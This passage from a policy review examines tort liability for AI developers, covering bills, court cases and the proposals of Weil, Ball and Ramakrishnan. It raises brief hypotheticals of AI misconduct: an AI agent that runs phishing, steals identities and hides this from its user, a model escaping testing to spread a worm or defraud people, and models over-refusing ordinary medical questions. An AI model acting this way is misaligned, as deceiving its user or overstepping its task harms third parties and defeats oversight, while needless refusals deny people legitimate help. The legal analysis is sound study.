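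Governments usually bring public nuisance claims. A private plaintiff can sue only if it suffered a different kind of injury from the rest of the public. If the worm disabled a city's emergency telephone lines, the city could argue that the developer had interfered with a public right. Damage to thousands of privately owned computers would be a weaker basis for a claim, because many private injuries do not necessarily amount to an injury to a shared right.

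Recent opioid decisions make nuisance claims less promising. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. Ohio's Supreme Court had allowed Cincinnati's nuisance claim against gun makers in 2002, but it decided in 2024 that the state's products liability statute now bars nuisance claims over the sale of products.

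### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment would probably protect the developer less in the worm case than in a case about conversation. Courts have recognised computer code as speech, but they give legislatures more freedom to regulate what code does when it runs. The worm's victims would be suing over damage to their machines, which occurred without anyone having to read the code or be persuaded by it.

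OpenAI has a stronger free-speech argument in its dispute with the widow of a man killed at Florida State University, because the alleged harm depends on how the gunman responded to ChatGPT's words. OpenAI could cite *James v. Meow Media* (2002), in which a federal appeals court rejected claims that video games, films and websites had led a teenager to commit a school shooting. However, those works were available to a general audience, while ChatGPT was replying to what one person typed.

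Practical help with a crime also receives less protection than general discussion of violence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to assist criminals. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI are unlikely to get a similar concession, so they would need to persuade a court that carelessness is enough.

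Section 230 is a less natural fit, because it applies only to information that someone else provided. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the statute does not protect software in general. A company also loses protection for content it helped to create or develop. A developer whose model wrote most of the worm would struggle to argue that the code came entirely from the criminal. It would have a better argument if the criminal pasted in a finished worm and asked the model only to correct the formatting.

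### What legislators have done since

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on products liability. It would treat AI systems as products, which would remove the first obstacle for the worm's victims. They would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused their losses. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, opponents worry that unclear liability could deter start-ups, while supporters think the prospect of liability makes companies consider safety during design.

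Some advocates want states to act as well. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model state bill drafted for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The bill would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also authorise joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the companies responsible. This would help a victim if a small company that built an app on a large developer's model could not pay.

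California has already enacted a narrower measure, AB 316, which has been in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the worm escaped during testing, the developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own.

Under AB 316, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, and can raise other defences. The developer in the main worm example could therefore still argue that the criminal's attack was a superseding cause. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, but that argument is close to the defence the statute forbids, and California's courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

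## How commentators received the report

Commentators have mostly cited RAND's report rather than reviewed it. The report is dated 21 August 2024, and the earliest known response is *AI Liability*, an October 2024 post on Bruce Arnold's law blog that adds no comments.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) cites the report for the claim that some form of tort liability almost certainly applies to developers already. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) recommends it as a primer on liability for catastrophic losses. Ramakrishnan cites it in his own 2026 article for its account of how developers release models and how easily others can remove the safeguards from published weights.

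Ball's citation is the most interesting of these because he accepts the report's general account of the law but argues for abolishing much of the liability it describes. No full review of the report has been found, so there is little direct criticism of its legal analysis.

Commentators have written much more about the report's underlying question of how much developers should have to pay when their models cause harm or criminals misuse them. Gabriel Weil, Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan each give a different answer. None was reviewing RAND's report, and Weil published his proposal six months before it came out.

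### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil, a law professor, summarised his proposal in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* in February 2024. He thinks negligence is too hard to prove because the victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. There may be no such precaution if nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe. Weil says courts would not count choosing not to build the model as a reasonable precaution.

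Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, compares the liability of AI developers to that of drivers. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to check similarly whether AI developers followed established safety practices, but not whether they should have built the model at all.

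Strict liability would give the developer a reason to consider every way of reducing the risk, including delay. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability.

Weil also helped design a narrower measure, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this from the user. The victims have no claim against a user who took reasonable care, and may be unable to identify a precaution the developer missed.

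Under the bill, plaintiffs would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it. They would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable. The bill would not help the victims of the computer worm, because the criminal in that example intended the attack.

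Weil's other main proposal concerns disasters that would cost more than any company could pay. He wants courts to charge for these risks in advance by awarding punitive damages when a model causes a smaller, related accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model creates a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. If there is a 50% chance that the same weakness will cause a minor accident first, punitive damages of $2 billion for that accident would make the developer face the full expected cost of the disaster.

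Courts could not easily do this under current law. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil acknowledges that no precedent exists for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. In replies to readers, he also concedes that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected few minor accidents before a major one. Developers might also learn to prevent the minor accidents without doing much about the major risk.

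Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that such a requirement would need careful design. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude.

Critics worry that heavier liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will still want to invest in it even if they have to pay for the harm it causes. But this does not fully answer the worry, because a developer receives only part of the value its model creates.

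To illustrate the problem, Ramakrishnan describes a user who asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse such questions far too often. Weil has suggested subsidies for beneficial AI, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help here because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered the question.

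### Ball's case for protecting developers

Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center and other institutions, accepts that developers should sometimes be liable. He thinks OpenAI, for example, should probably pay if one of its models escaped during testing and defrauded people. But he objects to holding developers liable for misuse by customers.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company. He argues that technologies like these have so many uses that legislators and regulators, rather than courts, should deal with their misuse. He also doubts that foreseeability would limit liability much, because people use intelligence in everything they do, so a developer could foresee almost any kind of harm.

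Ball also has practical objections. Plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more at fault. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue. Litigation is also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball reports that victims receive roughly half of the money that defendants pay in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

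Under his proposal, a government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards. Developers could choose to apply for certification, which would involve an annual audit. A certified developer would be immune from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Private organisations might compete for developers' business by being lenient. To prevent this, the commission could revoke the licence of an organisation that had been negligent, for example by ignoring violations. Every developer the organisation had certified would then lose its immunity.

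Ball's proposal would probably defeat the worm victims' claim if the developer were certified and had been careless but not grossly negligent. The victims could still sue the criminal, who is unlikely to have millions of dollars. Weil's argument about third parties applies to these victims. Customers who dislike a developer's safety record can go to a competitor, but people who never chose the product have no such influence over the company.

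The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because a developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, which a power company cannot do. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility.

His argument about uncertainty is stronger. With certification, developers would know in advance what they had to do, whereas a jury decides what was reasonable only after someone has been hurt. Certification would also give them a reason to meet a higher standard than the law now requires.

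### Ramakrishnan's 2026 article

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* presents his own views, not those of RAND or his co-authors on the 2024 report. Unlike the report, the article takes a position on what the law should be. He defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability, and his view on misuse falls between Weil's and Ball's.

He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it would be implausible to hold the developer liable merely for releasing the model. But he also calls the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse "indefensible". He attributes this view to some people in the industry and cites a 2024 post by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models.

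Ramakrishnan does not say how far liability for misuse should extend. He suggests that judges may need to dismiss many claims early so that developers do not withhold useful capabilities. Negligence law already lets judges do this by ruling that there was no duty of care or that no jury could reasonably find a breach. This flexibility is his main reason for preferring negligence, though it also makes results hard to predict, as Ball complains.

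Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's view that negligence law cannot cover the decision to build or release a dangerous model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for releasing a model that nobody knew how to make safe. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent, so courts have yet to decide the question.

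### Negligence and bankruptcy

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in harm. The developer can choose between three safety programmes and can lose at most $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected liability | Total cost under strict liability |
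|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that considered only money would choose the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if it knew a court would accept this as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster.

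Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes, but on his figures the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one. The comprehensive programme costs $150 million more and prevents a further $800 million in expected harm, so a court might well require it. But the developer would still save money by choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. He acknowledges that the problem remains severe under negligence.

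### Products liability and malfunctions

Ramakrishnan is open to using products liability alongside negligence, but argues that it cannot replace negligence. Products liability requires commercial distribution, so it would not apply if an employee stole a model's weights, or if a developer gave a copy to an outside tester who turned out to be working with criminals. It probably also would not apply if the developer published the weights without a commercial motive. Negligence could apply in all three cases.

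He would borrow the malfunction doctrine from products liability. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, for example, that behaviour alone would allow a jury to find that the developer had been careless. The family would not need an expert to identify what the developer did wrong, but they would still have to prove that the chatbot's behaviour caused the death. This would meet part of Weil's concern about proof without making developers liable who had taken reasonable care.

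### Why he now wants regulation

Ramakrishnan thinks that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating their models' risks, and that no liability rule can solve this problem, which he had already raised with van der Merwe and Anderljung in 2024. He adds that society depends heavily on developers for this research because they have most of the expertise and information.

Fear of lawsuits can also affect how a developer releases a model. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer's records may show what happened, but if the criminal downloads published weights, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by publishing the weights, the more dangerous method of release, although a jury might consider that careless.

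He suggests that legislatures could increase damages for developers that fail to look for or disclose harm, or make executives personally liable after some catastrophes. But he doubts these changes would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check their work before anyone is hurt.

This position is firmer than the 2024 report's tentative view on whether policymakers should add regulation. In a *Wall Street Journal* article published a month after the report, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. He now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that regulation is urgent.

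He and Ball approach liability differently, but in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they agreed that one of the main tasks of frontier AI regulation is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

### RAND's later work

RAND returned to the subject in September 2025 with *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a panel discussion. It lists courts as one of six tools that the participants proposed. The others are proactive governance, sector-specific rules, sandboxes (supervised trials of new technology), safe harbours and shared responsibility. Safe harbours protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions, as Ball's certification scheme would.

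In March 2026, RAND published *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a survey of experts on preventing AI catastrophes. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views. In January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds.

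The experts were not very optimistic about any of the categories. They were unsure whether most were desirable or feasible, and had become more sceptical about feasibility by the end. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the two most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were among the least promising.

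RAND's summary gives no separate rating for liability measures, so it does not show whether the experts would have preferred Weil's approach or Ball's. The experts supported incentives to disclose risks, which fits Ramakrishnan's concern that lawsuits discourage companies from looking for risks. But they were pessimistic about mandatory audits, which resemble the independent checks he wants.

The experts also thought that comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues suggest that progress may depend on states and voluntary measures. California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols. The survey is limited evidence of what experts think now, because it had only 24 participants, who answered more than a year before publication.
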